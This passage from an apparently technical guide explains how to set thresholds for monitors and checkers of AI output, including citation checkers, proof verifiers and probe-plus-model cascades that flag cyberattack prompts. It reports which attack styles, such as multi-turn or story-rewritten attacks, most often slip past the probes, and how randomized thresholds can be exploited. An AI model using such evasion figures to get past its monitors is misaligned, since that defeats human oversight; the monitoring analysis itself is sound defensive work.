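| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Flags | Caught | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1% | 40% | 140 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 29% |
| Middle | 1% | 70% | 1,069 | 70 | 999 | 30 | 6.5% |
| Lenient | 5% | 90% | 5,085 | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |

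### Putting a price on each mistake

The most direct method is to decide how many false alarms one miss is worth and add up the day's mistakes in that unit.

| One miss costs as much as | Flag nothing | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | **100** | 160 | 1,029 | 5,005 |
| 10 false alarms | 1,000 | **700** | 1,299 | 5,095 |
| 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 6,100 | **3,999** | 5,995 |
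| 500 false alarms | 50,000 | 30,100 | 15,999 | **9,995** |

The best threshold depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If that number is below about 2.5, the checker isn't worth running at any of these thresholds. From about 2.5 to 30, the strict threshold is best. Moving from strict to middle catches 30 more positives and adds 899 false alarms, so it is worthwhile once a miss is as bad as about 30 false alarms. Moving from middle to lenient catches 20 more positives and adds 3,996 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only once a miss is as bad as about 200.

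Precision can mislead here because it averages over all the flags. It is 1.8% at the lenient threshold, but only 0.5% of the 4,016 flags added by moving there from the middle threshold are correct.

An operator who can't say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still manage with a range, since any ratio between 30 and 200 leads to the middle threshold. Knowing only that a miss is worse leaves all three thresholds open in this example, although Smits (2010) argues in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that it's enough to know which mistake is more important to avoid.

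The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let $p$ be the probability that the case is a positive, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Leaving the case alone costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Flagging is at least as good when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

This is the standard rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) for cases where correct decisions carry no penalty. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%. If it is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 0.5%, the same as the share of positives among the flags that the lenient threshold adds.

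On a ROC curve, the rule picks out the point with a particular slope. Lowering the threshold a little raises recall by $\Delta r$ and the false positive rate by $\Delta f$. With base rate $b$, the gain is $b\,c_{FN}\,\Delta r$ per case and the loss is $(1-b)\,c_{FP}\,\Delta f$, and they balance where

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta f} = \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

If the base rate is 0.1% and a miss is treated as 30 times as bad as a false positive, the slope at the best operating point is about 33, so each extra percentage point of false positive rate has to add about 33 points of recall. The best point moves left, toward the steep end of the curve, as positives become rarer, and moves right as misses become worse relative to false positives.

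It is easy to get costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, which scikit-learn also uses in its tutorial. The dataset comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is, so the two refusal costs must be equal.

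The same rule applies to escalation. A review costs $c_R$ whether the flag is right or wrong, so if a miss does harm $L$, a false alarm wastes $c_R$ and a catch saves only $L - c_R$. Putting these values into the rule gives a threshold of $c_R/L$. A case is worth reviewing if the probability that it is positive, multiplied by the harm a review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review.

The harm can also differ from case to case. Elkan gives a card company's payoffs for a transaction of $x$ dollars. Refusing the transaction gains the company $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses $x$ if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of $x$ if it is legitimate. The company should therefore refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above 3.8%. The operator of a lie detector could likewise use a lower threshold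 for agents that can move money.

### Checking that the scores are probabilities

The cost rule needs scores that are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. You can check this by grouping labelled cases by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of positives. If 200 references have scores averaging 0.85, about 170 of them should be fabricated. If only 120 are, the checker's scores are too high in that range.

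Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size. In HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues call an ECE below 0.05 excellent and one above 0.2 unreliable. They report 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.297 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also has the lowest false positive rate of the language models, so a checker that rarely raises false alarms can still be poorly calibrated.

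The scores need to be accurate near the threshold, not just on average, because the cost rule uses them only there. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the threshold is very low, and few of the cases that score near it are positive. If a group of 1,000 such cases has 30 positives, the 95% interval for the true share of positives is about 2.0% to 4.3%, which is too wide to tell whether a threshold of 3.2% is in the right place.

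Calibration also holds only at the base rate where someone measured it. Elkan derives a correction for a change from base rate $b$ to $b'$, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a citation checker is perfectly calibrated on HALLMARK's development set, where 54.2% of references are fabricated. If the base rate were 2% instead, a reference with a score of 0.9 would have a 13% chance of being fabricated, and one with a score of 0.99 would have a 63% chance. These figures assume, as the formula for precision did, that only the mix of positives and negatives changes.

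Many checkers rank cases well but give scores that aren't probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while tending to put cases in the right order, and recommends finding the threshold empirically. The operator can compute

$$\text{cost per case} = b\,(1-r)\,c_{FN} + (1-b)\,f\,c_{FP}$$

at each row of the sweep, using the base rate expected in use, and take the row with the lowest cost. This works for any score, including a share of reject votes.

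### Capping one kind of mistake

People who find it hard to quantify the harm of a miss can often still set a maximum acceptable error rate. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps one error rate and minimizes the other. With a cap of 1% on the false positive rate, the operator in the example would choose the middle threshold. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, points out that cost weights don't give explicit control over either rate.

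A cap on the false positive rate gives the same threshold whatever the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, illustrates this with two bell curves of scores, one for each class, whose means are two standard deviations apart. A 5% cap puts the threshold 1.65 standard deviations above the mean negative score. On the same scale, the threshold that maximises accuracy is 1 when the classes are equally common. It falls to 0.65 when positives are twice as common as negatives, and the false positive rate rises to 25.7%. If positives made up 2% of cases, the threshold would be 2.95 and recall would be 17%.

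A stable threshold is useful when nobody knows the base rate, but its precision still changes with the base rate. In the example, the middle threshold's precision is 6.5%, and it would be 41% if positives were ten times as common.

The error rate to cap is the one for mistakes that nobody can correct later. Nie and colleagues cap the share of valid proofs that a verifier rejects, since nobody would look at those proofs again. A security team that is more worried about missed attacks would instead require a minimum recall, such as 80%, and accept the resulting false alarms. In the example, that means choosing the lenient threshold.

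Setting a cap on the share of valid proofs lost still implies a judgment about how many expert readings a valid proof is worth. Using votes from gpt-5-mini on Putnam100, Nie and colleagues could reject 28.5% of invalid proofs when they allowed no valid proof to be lost, 58.1% with a 5% cap and 75.4% with a 10% cap. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate proofs, 100 of them valid. Moving from no losses to a 5% cap loses five valid proofs and spares the experts from reading about 266 invalid ones, or 53 for each valid proof lost. Moving from 5% to 10% spares them only another 31 for each additional valid proof lost. A laboratory that settles on 5% is therefore valuing a valid proof at between 31 and 53 readings. The upper number is rough because the figure for no losses varied a lot between resampling trials, but the calculation is a good way to check whether a round number like 5% matches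 what people want.

The choice of threshold needs a safety margin. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) showed in a simulation that choosing the threshold whose measured rate just meets the cap doesn't reliably keep the true rate below the cap.

### Working within the reviewers' capacity

Sometimes the number of reviewers settles the matter. The share of cases that a checker flags is the denominator of the precision formula:

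$$b\,r + (1-b)\,f$$

If the team in the example can review at most 1,500 cases a day, it cannot use the lenient threshold. When positives are this rare, nearly all the cases it reviews are false alarms, so the review limit caps the false positive rate at a little over 1.4%.

The middle threshold would leave about 430 reviews unused. The team could instead rank the day's cases and read the top 1,500, which only requires the scores to put cases in a sensible order. The threshold would then change from day to day, and on a day with unusually many positives, some would go unread that would have been read on a quiet day. A fixed threshold applies the same standard every day, but the workload varies. If it fills the team's time on an average day, it will flag too many cases on about half of all days.

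A more lenient threshold can be worthwhile even when a team doesn't currently have the capacity to review everything it would flag. If a miss does as much harm as 500 false alarms, moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one adds 3,996 false alarms but prevents harm equivalent to 10,000. An operator in that position should ask for more reviewers.

### F1 and Youden's index

Software often offers to pick the threshold that maximises F1 or Youden's index. Neither asks the user for costs, but both assume some.

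F1 is 2TP divided by 2TP + FP + FN, and this denominator equals the number of flags plus the number of positives. Flagging one more case, which has probability $p$ of being positive, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2p$ to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if $2p$ is larger than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy, 2014) proves that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1.

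By the cost rule, setting the threshold at half the checker's best F1 treats a miss as $(2-F_1)/F_1$ times as harmful as a false alarm. This ratio is 1.5 for a checker with a best F1 of 0.8 and 19 for one with a best F1 of 0.1. Because the ratio depends on how good the checker is, it makes no sense as a measure of relative harm. Lipton and colleagues show that, in the extreme case of a checker with no information, maximising F1 means flagging everything.

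Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, is recall minus the false positive rate, or $J = r - f$. On a ROC plot, it's the height of the curve above the diagonal, and it peaks where the curve has a slope of 1. Putting a slope of 1 into the cost formula gives

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{1-b}{b}$$

so maximising the index means pricing a miss at the odds against a positive. At a base rate of 2% a miss counts as 49 false alarms, and at 0.1% as 999.

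Youden's index gives equal weight to the two error *rates*, which is the same as giving equal weight to each mistake only when half of the cases are positives. Many users believe that it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of cut-offs for a cognitive test, describes it that way, but rightly adds that the index rarely fits real needs. Smits gives an invented example of two groups of 120 patients, with 25% sick in one and 75% in the other. At each of three cut-offs, the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so Youden's index selects the same cut-off, the middle one, for both. In the first group, this counts one misclassified sick patient as heavily as three misclassified healthy ones, while in the second it counts one misclassified healthy patient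 as heavily as three misclassified sick ones.

In the 100,000-case example, the lenient threshold has the highest Youden's index (0.85) and the strict one has the highest F1 (0.33). Accuracy is highest if the checker flags nothing. A developer could justify almost any threshold by choosing among these measures.

Smits does defend the index for some screening programmes, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor and it is reasonable to weight misses heavily. For a test still in development, Smits advises against setting any cut-off yet. Once a cut-off is needed, deciding which error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one, according to *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a later article on the index.

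### Two thresholds with a reviewer between them

So far every flag has gone to a reviewer. A system can also act automatically on the highest scores, pass the lowest, and send only the cases in between to a reviewer. A wrong automatic action is usually much worse than a wasted review, so $c_{FP}$ now stands for a harm such as rejecting an honest author's paper.

If reviewers are always right and a review costs $c_R$, a review is the cheapest of the three options when

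$$\frac{c_R}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_{FP}}$$

Suppose a wrong rejection costs as much as 20 reviews and a miss costs as much as 50. Reviewers should see every case whose probability of needing rejection is between 2% and 95%. If reviews became 15 times as expensive, the lower limit would rise to 30% and the upper limit would fall to 25%, so no case would be worth reviewing and a single threshold would be best.

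*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) starts from a fixed number of reviews instead. If the goal is to get as many cases right as possible, reviewers should read the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5, because an automatic decision is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. If the goal is F1, the band of reviewed cases shifts downward, because the best single threshold is half the F1 it achieves.

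Their simulations used 10,000 cases with most scores near 0 or 1. Reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and each further review added less. On scores from their own system for matching duplicate records, they estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. But they had no labels for those pairs, and the estimate assumes the system's probabilities are correct, so it would be just as high if the system gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

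Muric and Minton propose maximising the expected number of positives that the system or a reviewer identifies. Cases above the upper threshold count toward this number whether or not anyone reviews them, so the best solution is to act automatically on every case and send none to reviewers. Muric and Minton note that other objectives fit the same method, and minimising total cost or maximising total correct decisions would avoid this problem.

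Real reviewers also make mistakes, a problem that Muric and Minton leave for later work. Suppose that reviewers in the 100,000-case example recognise 90% of the positives they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. At the middle threshold, they would confirm 63 of the 70 positives and about 20 of the 999 negatives. Their mistakes would lower the recall of the whole process from 70% to 63%, and about a quarter of the confirmed cases would be wrong.

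### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap checker forwards its uncertain cases to a more expensive checker instead of a reviewer. Let $r_1$ be the share of positives that the cheap checker flags outright, $u_P$ the share of positives it forwards, and $r_2$ the share of *those* that the expensive checker flags. Let $f_1$, $u_N$ and $f_2$ be the same shares for negatives. Then

$$\text{recall} = r_1 + u_P\,r_2, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f_1 + u_N\,f_2$$

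Even a perfect second stage can't undo the cheap checker's false alarms or recover the positives that the checker clears, so the false positive rate can't fall below $f_1$ and recall can't exceed $r_1 + u_P$.

The second checker's published rates are a poor guide to $r_2$ and $f_2$, because the forwarded cases are usually harder than average. For example, the first checker might flag 50% of the positives and forward another 40%. If the second checker's 95% recall on ordinary cases held for the forwarded ones, the combined recall would be 88%. If it catches only 80% of the forwarded positives, the combined recall is 82%. Moving either threshold changes which cases are forwarded, and so changes $r_2$ and $f_2$.

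For this reason, a cascade needs its own sweep over pairs of thresholds. The easiest way is to run both checkers once on every labelled case, including those the first checker would never forward. The evaluator can then compute the result for any pair of thresholds from the saved scores.

#### The HALLMARK cascade

In the HALLMARK cascade, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could make up to five database lookups for each reference that the rule-based bibtex-updater forwarded. Kim and colleagues counted a reference as flagged if neither stage could resolve it.

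| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% |
| Sonnet alone, no lookups | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% |
| Sonnet on every reference, free to call bibtex-updater | 0.990 | 0.431 | 4% |
| Cascade, development set | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% |
| Cascade, test set | 0.990 | 0.058 | 26% |

The cascade figures are an upper bound because the tool and the benchmark share an origin, but the comparison with the third row is still informative. Both arrangements combine the same model and tool and have the same recall, but the false positive rate is more than ten times as high when the model sees every reference.

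Kim and colleagues attribute most of this to the fact that the models tend to flag a reference as soon as one database has no record of it. They tested this approach separately with three databases and a simple title match, in effect sweeping a threshold on the number of databases that lack the title. Flagging a reference if at least one database lacked the title gave a recall of 0.835 and a false positive rate of 0.729. Requiring at least two gave 0.417 and 0.201, and requiring all three gave 0.251 and 0.049.

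The cascade's recall and false positive rate on the development set come almost entirely from its first stage, the rule-based tool. That tool decided 882 of 1,119 references and forwarded the other 237 to Sonnet, which called 151 hallucinated and two valid, and left 84 unresolved. Since unresolved references counted as flagged, flagging all 237 without consulting Sonnet would have changed only two verdicts. Sonnet may still help reviewers by separating the references it judges hallucinated from those it cannot resolve.

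The counts also show that the workload depends on the base rate of fabricated references. The whole cascade raised about 19 false alarms and Sonnet cleared two references, so at most 21 of the 237 forwarded references were genuine. The tool therefore forwarded more than a third of the fabricated references but at most about 4% of the genuine ones. On the benchmark, 21% of references reached the language model, but at a 2% base rate fewer than 5% would.

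Kim and colleagues give no cost for the cascade, but they estimate that Sonnet with lookups costs $13.25 per 1,000 references. At that price, the second stage would cost about $2.80 per 1,000 references on the benchmark and less than 65 cents at a 2% base rate. At the 2% rate, a conference with 10,000 references would spend a few dollars on the second stage. Having people check the resulting 560 to 770 flags would cost much more.

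#### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues also used one of their cyberattack probes as the first stage of a cascade. The probe forwards prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when its classification is uncertain. It costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as querying a language model, because Gemini produces the activations anyway.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. When weights apply to error rates, as in Youden's index, the number of false alarms treated as equivalent to one miss depends on the base rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, weights of 50 and 5 would make a miss as bad as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts. An earlier version of the work gave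 misses a weight of 1, which would make a miss as bad as about 200 false alarms at the same base rate. They raised the weight because the probes missed too many attacks, and published both sets of results.

| | Flash alone | Probe, weight 5 for misses | Probe, weight 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False positives, short prompts that resemble attacks | 14.1% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
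| Missed, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed, attacks spread over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Missed, attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The probe and Flash are good at different things, so a combination can beat both. On the test data, with the weight of 5, the weighted error was 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the probe. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts forwarded at the cascade's best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Kramár and colleagues swept the thresholds on the test data, and most settings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

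Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage didn't help. Its weighted error was slightly higher than Flash's, and cascades with Flash were better at every level of spending.

To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by forwarding every case to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more cases, starting from those with its lowest and highest scores. At each step they add cases from whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. The error can fall at first, if the probe is right on cases the language model gets wrong. This method beats a band of equal width on either side of a single threshold, because the two kinds of mistake have different weights.

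To meet an exact budget, an operator may have to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt, just as choosing at random between two thresholds gives the points between them on a ROC curve. The setting with the lowest error never requires a random choice. Kramár and colleagues advise against randomizing for security, since an attacker can resend a prompt until the choice goes in their favor.

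## Plotting what escalation catches and what it costs

ROC and precision-recall curves don't show how many cases go to review or how much harm each kind of mistake does. An operator can work out both from a sweep, as in the previous section, but several other plots show them directly on an axis.

### Recall against workload

The simplest of these plots has recall on the vertical axis and the share of all cases sent to review on the horizontal axis. That share is $b\,r + (1-b)\,f$, as before. The 100,000-case example gives three points on the plot.

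| Threshold | Share reviewed | Recall | Reviews per catch | Reviews per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.14% | 40% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 1.07% | 70% | 15.3 | 31 |
| Lenient | 5.09% | 90% | 56.5 | 201 |

On a plot of recall against the share of cases reviewed, a team that can review 1,500 of 100,000 cases reads its recall from the curve at 1.5%. Reviewing cases at random would give the diagonal, and a perfect checker would reach full recall once the share reviewed equals the base rate.

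This plot can mislead when positives are more common in the test set than in use. On HALLMARK, where about 54% of the references are fabricated, Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 28% of the references to catch 48% of the fabrications, which looks only a little better than picking at random. At a 2% base rate, it would catch the same 48% by flagging under 6% of the references. The evaluator should therefore calculate the horizontal axis from the base rate expected in use.

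### Risk against coverage

If the checker decides the clear cases alone and escalates the doubtful ones, the operator also needs to know how often it is wrong about the cases it decides. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate, called the risk, against the coverage, which is the share of cases the checker decides alone.

Computing the risk-coverage curve starts with sorting the cases from most to least confident. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the point for the first $i$ of $n$ cases has a coverage of $i/n$ and a risk equal to the number of mistakes among those cases divided by $i$. For example, with a verdict threshold of 0.5, the ten-case checker's confidence is the score for a flagged case and one minus the score for an unflagged one. Cases with equal confidence enter the covered set together.

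| Lowest confidence accepted | Decided alone | Mistakes | Coverage | Risk | Mistakes as a share of all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, compares such curves with deferring cases at random, which gives a flat line at the overall error rate of 40%. It also reports the coverage available at a target risk. For example, an operator who accepts a risk of 15% could let this checker decide 70% of cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

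The area under the curve is harder to use. It estimates the average risk for someone who picks a coverage level at random, which no operator does. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it also gives a great deal of weight to the most confident mistakes. Among 1,000 cases, a mistake on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to the area as a mistake on the 500th most confident. They prefer to divide the mistakes by *all* cases, as in the last column of the table, which reduces that ratio to 2. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, this change substantially altered the rankings on five.

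Pooling can distort the area too. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and calibrates the scores separately for each, so a confidence of 0.9 may mean different things in different parts. The paper therefore reports the area for each part and uses the pooled curve only as an illustration.

For rare positives, the bigger problem is that risk, like accuracy, can look good even when the checker catches nothing. If reviewers see every flag in the 100,000-case example, the risk is 0.06% at the strict threshold, 0.01% at the lenient one, and only 0.1% if the checker flags nothing. A risk-coverage curve for a lie detector or a citation checker therefore needs a recall curve beside it.

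### The frontier over pairs of thresholds

Sweeping two thresholds produces a cloud of points, one for each pair of thresholds. The frontier consists of the pairs that no other pair can beat without more review. For the ten-case checker, with a reviewer who is always right, the frontier has three points.

| Cases reviewed | Mistakes left | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
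| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Reviewing one case leaves as many mistakes as reviewing none, and reviewing three or four is no better than reviewing two.

Muric and Minton drew frontiers from 900 threshold pairs, combining 30 lower thresholds between 0.01 and 0.50 with 30 upper thresholds between 0.50 and 0.99. They plotted F1, precision and recall separately against the share of cases reviewed. In their simulation with scores bunched evenly near 0 and 1, precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall climbed more gradually. The F1 frontier alone would hide this difference, so an operator who relied on it and mainly wanted to avoid misses would expect too much from a small review team.

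A frontier can only contain pairs that someone tried. Every review band in this grid reaches 0.5, so the grid leaves out, for example, a system that reviews scores between 0.02 and 0.30 and acts automatically on anything higher. That system could be the best if a wrong automatic action is only slightly worse than a review. The frontier also consists of the best of 900 results on the same cases, so some of its points are there by luck.

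### Cost curves

A cost curve shows which threshold is best as the base rate and the costs of mistakes change. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the base rate and the costs into one number for the horizontal axis:

$$x = \frac{b\,c_{FN}}{b\,c_{FN} + (1-b)\,c_{FP}}$$

If the checker got every case wrong, $x$ would be the share of the total cost that came from misses. The vertical axis is the checker's actual cost as a fraction of that worst possible total:

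$$y = (1-r)\,x + f\,(1-x)$$

Each threshold is therefore a straight line from the false positive rate on the left edge to the miss rate on the right. Flagging nothing gives the diagonal from 0 up to 1, and flagging everything gives the diagonal from 1 down to 0. A threshold is worth using only where its line is below both diagonals.

| Threshold | Left edge | Right edge | Range of $x$ where it beats both diagonals |
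|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.2% to 62% |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.4% to 77% |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.3% to 90% |

With a base rate of 0.1% and a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, $x$ is 9.1%. There, the middle line has a height of 3.6%, the other two are at about 5.5%, and flagging nothing is at 9.1%. The operator can also see how far $x$ could move before another threshold's line became the lowest. Working that out from a ROC curve would take several calculations.

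Drummond and Holte used the plot to show how easily researchers overlook the diagonals. They approximately reproduced an earlier comparison of two ways of training a classifier on sonar data, which had used cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. The last two ratios fell outside the useful range of both methods, because putting every case in the same class would have had a lower cost.

The height of a cost curve is relative, so it doesn't show the total in dollars or hours. People usually draw only the lowest line at each $x$, which assumes that the operator always finds the best threshold. Drummond and Holte warn that someone who picks thresholds this way needs fresh data to measure the result. They also recommend an ROC curve instead of a cost curve when the number of reviewers is fixed, because the point for that limit falls outside the normal range of the cost plot.

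### Decision curves

Decision curves come from medicine, where Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a way to judge prediction models by their consequences using only the data from the test. Their starting point was the threshold probability $p$, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. By the cost rule, a threshold of 10% means that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. That single number replaces a full list of costs, and gives

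$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $N$ is the number of cases. The plot has $p$ on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everything has $b - (1-b)\,p/(1-p)$, which falls to zero when $p$ equals the base rate.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a test for aggressive prostate cancer with 40% recall and a 10% false positive rate, used in a group of men, 10% of whom have the disease. The formula gives these values.

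| Threshold probability | False alarms that one catch is worth | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. At a threshold of 10%, the test finds four cancers per 100 men and causes nine unnecessary biopsies. That result is worth as much as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 5%, biopsying everyone is better than using the test.

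*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to find where the lines cross. A test beats flagging nothing when its precision is above $p$, and beats flagging everything when the share of positives among unflagged cases is below $p$. For the prostate test, the precision is 4/13 and that share is 6/87, so the test is useful when $p$ is between 6.9% and 31%.

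The same rule can be used to choose between two of the citation checkers. At a 2% base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats both checking every reference and checking none for thresholds between 1.1% and 16%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 does so between 0.6% and 2.6%. The two checkers' lines cross at 1.3%. An editor should therefore prefer DeepSeek only if they would check at most somewhere between about 73 and 160 genuine references to catch one more fabrication. An editor willing to check more than that should check every reference. At the benchmark's own base rate, DeepSeek would look like the better choice for any threshold up to 44%.

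#### Objections and common mistakes

A standard decision curve uses $p$ as the cut-off on the score, so it needs calibrated scores, which is its most serious limitation for checkers of AI output. Vickers and colleagues count this as a strength because poor calibration can lead to bad decisions. A man with a 40% risk of cancer may refuse a biopsy if he is told the risk is 4%. An operator who picks the threshold from a sweep doesn't have that problem. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests drawing a second curve with the highest net benefit that any cut-off achieves at each $p$. The gap between the two curves shows how much net benefit recalibration could add. For a share of reject votes, only the second curve makes sense, and it is somewhat optimistic for the same reason as the lowest line on a cost plot.

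A second objection is that net benefit compares checkers fairly at one threshold probability, but averaging it over several requires an assumption about how the harms change. The formula holds the value of a catch fixed and varies the harm of a false alarm. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) notes that one could instead fix the harm of a false alarm. Suppose checker A is ahead by one catch per 1,000 cases at $p$ = 5%, and checker B is ahead by two at $p$ = 20%. B has the better average when net benefit is measured in catches, but A has the better average when it is measured in false alarms, because A's lead is then worth 19 and B's only 8. If neither checker is best throughout, Millard and colleagues advise working out the harms for the situation at hand.

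Vickers and colleagues also reject confidence intervals for most decision curves. They argue that if one bus route home averaged 30 minutes and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That is right when someone must choose today. But the operator of a checker can often label more cases before choosing, and a confidence interval helps to decide whether that is worthwhile, a use that Vickers and colleagues allow.

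People also misuse the curves by setting the threshold $p$ in the range where the checker looks best. They have to determine $p$ from the harms before reading the curve. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* gives an example in which the stated harms imply a threshold of 10%, which favours a biopsy for every man. Someone who read the curve at 25% would wrongly choose a prediction model instead.

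A plot should cover only thresholds that a reasonable person might hold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% for escalating samples to an expert, but interprets only those up to 30%. Within that range, a missed cancer counts as much as 2.3 to 19 unnecessary escalations.

### Reviews per valid result

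Where experts read whatever the verifier *passes*, the cost to plot is the number of readings per valid result. With $v$ as the share of candidates that are valid, the formula from the opening section, which comes from Nie and colleagues, is

$$\text{reviews per retained valid solution} = 1 + \frac{(1-v)\times\text{share of invalid passed}}{v\times\text{share of valid passed}}$$

When $v$ = 5%, an expert without a verifier reads 20 solutions for each valid one. If the verifier passes 95% of the valid solutions, the formula simplifies to 1 plus 20 times the share of invalid solutions it passes. The table uses the rejection rates that Nie and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-120b with at most 5% of valid proofs lost.

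| | Invalid passed, Putnam100 | Reviews per valid proof | Invalid passed, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 61.6% | 13.3 | 64.1% | 13.8 |
| OSVERIFY | 29.6% | 6.9 | 42.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVERIFY with further training | 10.4% | 3.1 | 37.7% | 8.5 |

FirstProof-Eval consists of research-level problems, where the verifiers save less reading.

The useful plot has the share of valid solutions lost on the horizontal axis and reviews per valid solution on the vertical. Reviews per valid solution is misleading alone because it ignores valid solutions that the verifier rejects. A verifier that passed only one solution in a thousand would score a perfect 1 if that solution was valid. For voting with gpt-5-mini on Putnam100, raising the limit on the share of valid solutions lost from 5% to 10% reduces reviews per valid solution from 9.4 to 6.2.

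### Adding the reviewer's mistakes

Nearly all of these plots assume that every reviewed case is decided correctly. Traub and colleagues describe a metric that makes this assumption explicit by setting the error of every reviewed case to zero before computing an area. Under that assumption, more review can never make the decisions worse, so every frontier approaches perfect performance as the workload grows.

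The results change with the fallible reviewers from the previous section, who have 90% and 2% rates. The table extends that example to all three thresholds, at a threshold probability of 1%, where each false alarm sent to review subtracts 1/99 of a catch. It assumes that wrongly confirming a negative does as much harm as a catch does good.

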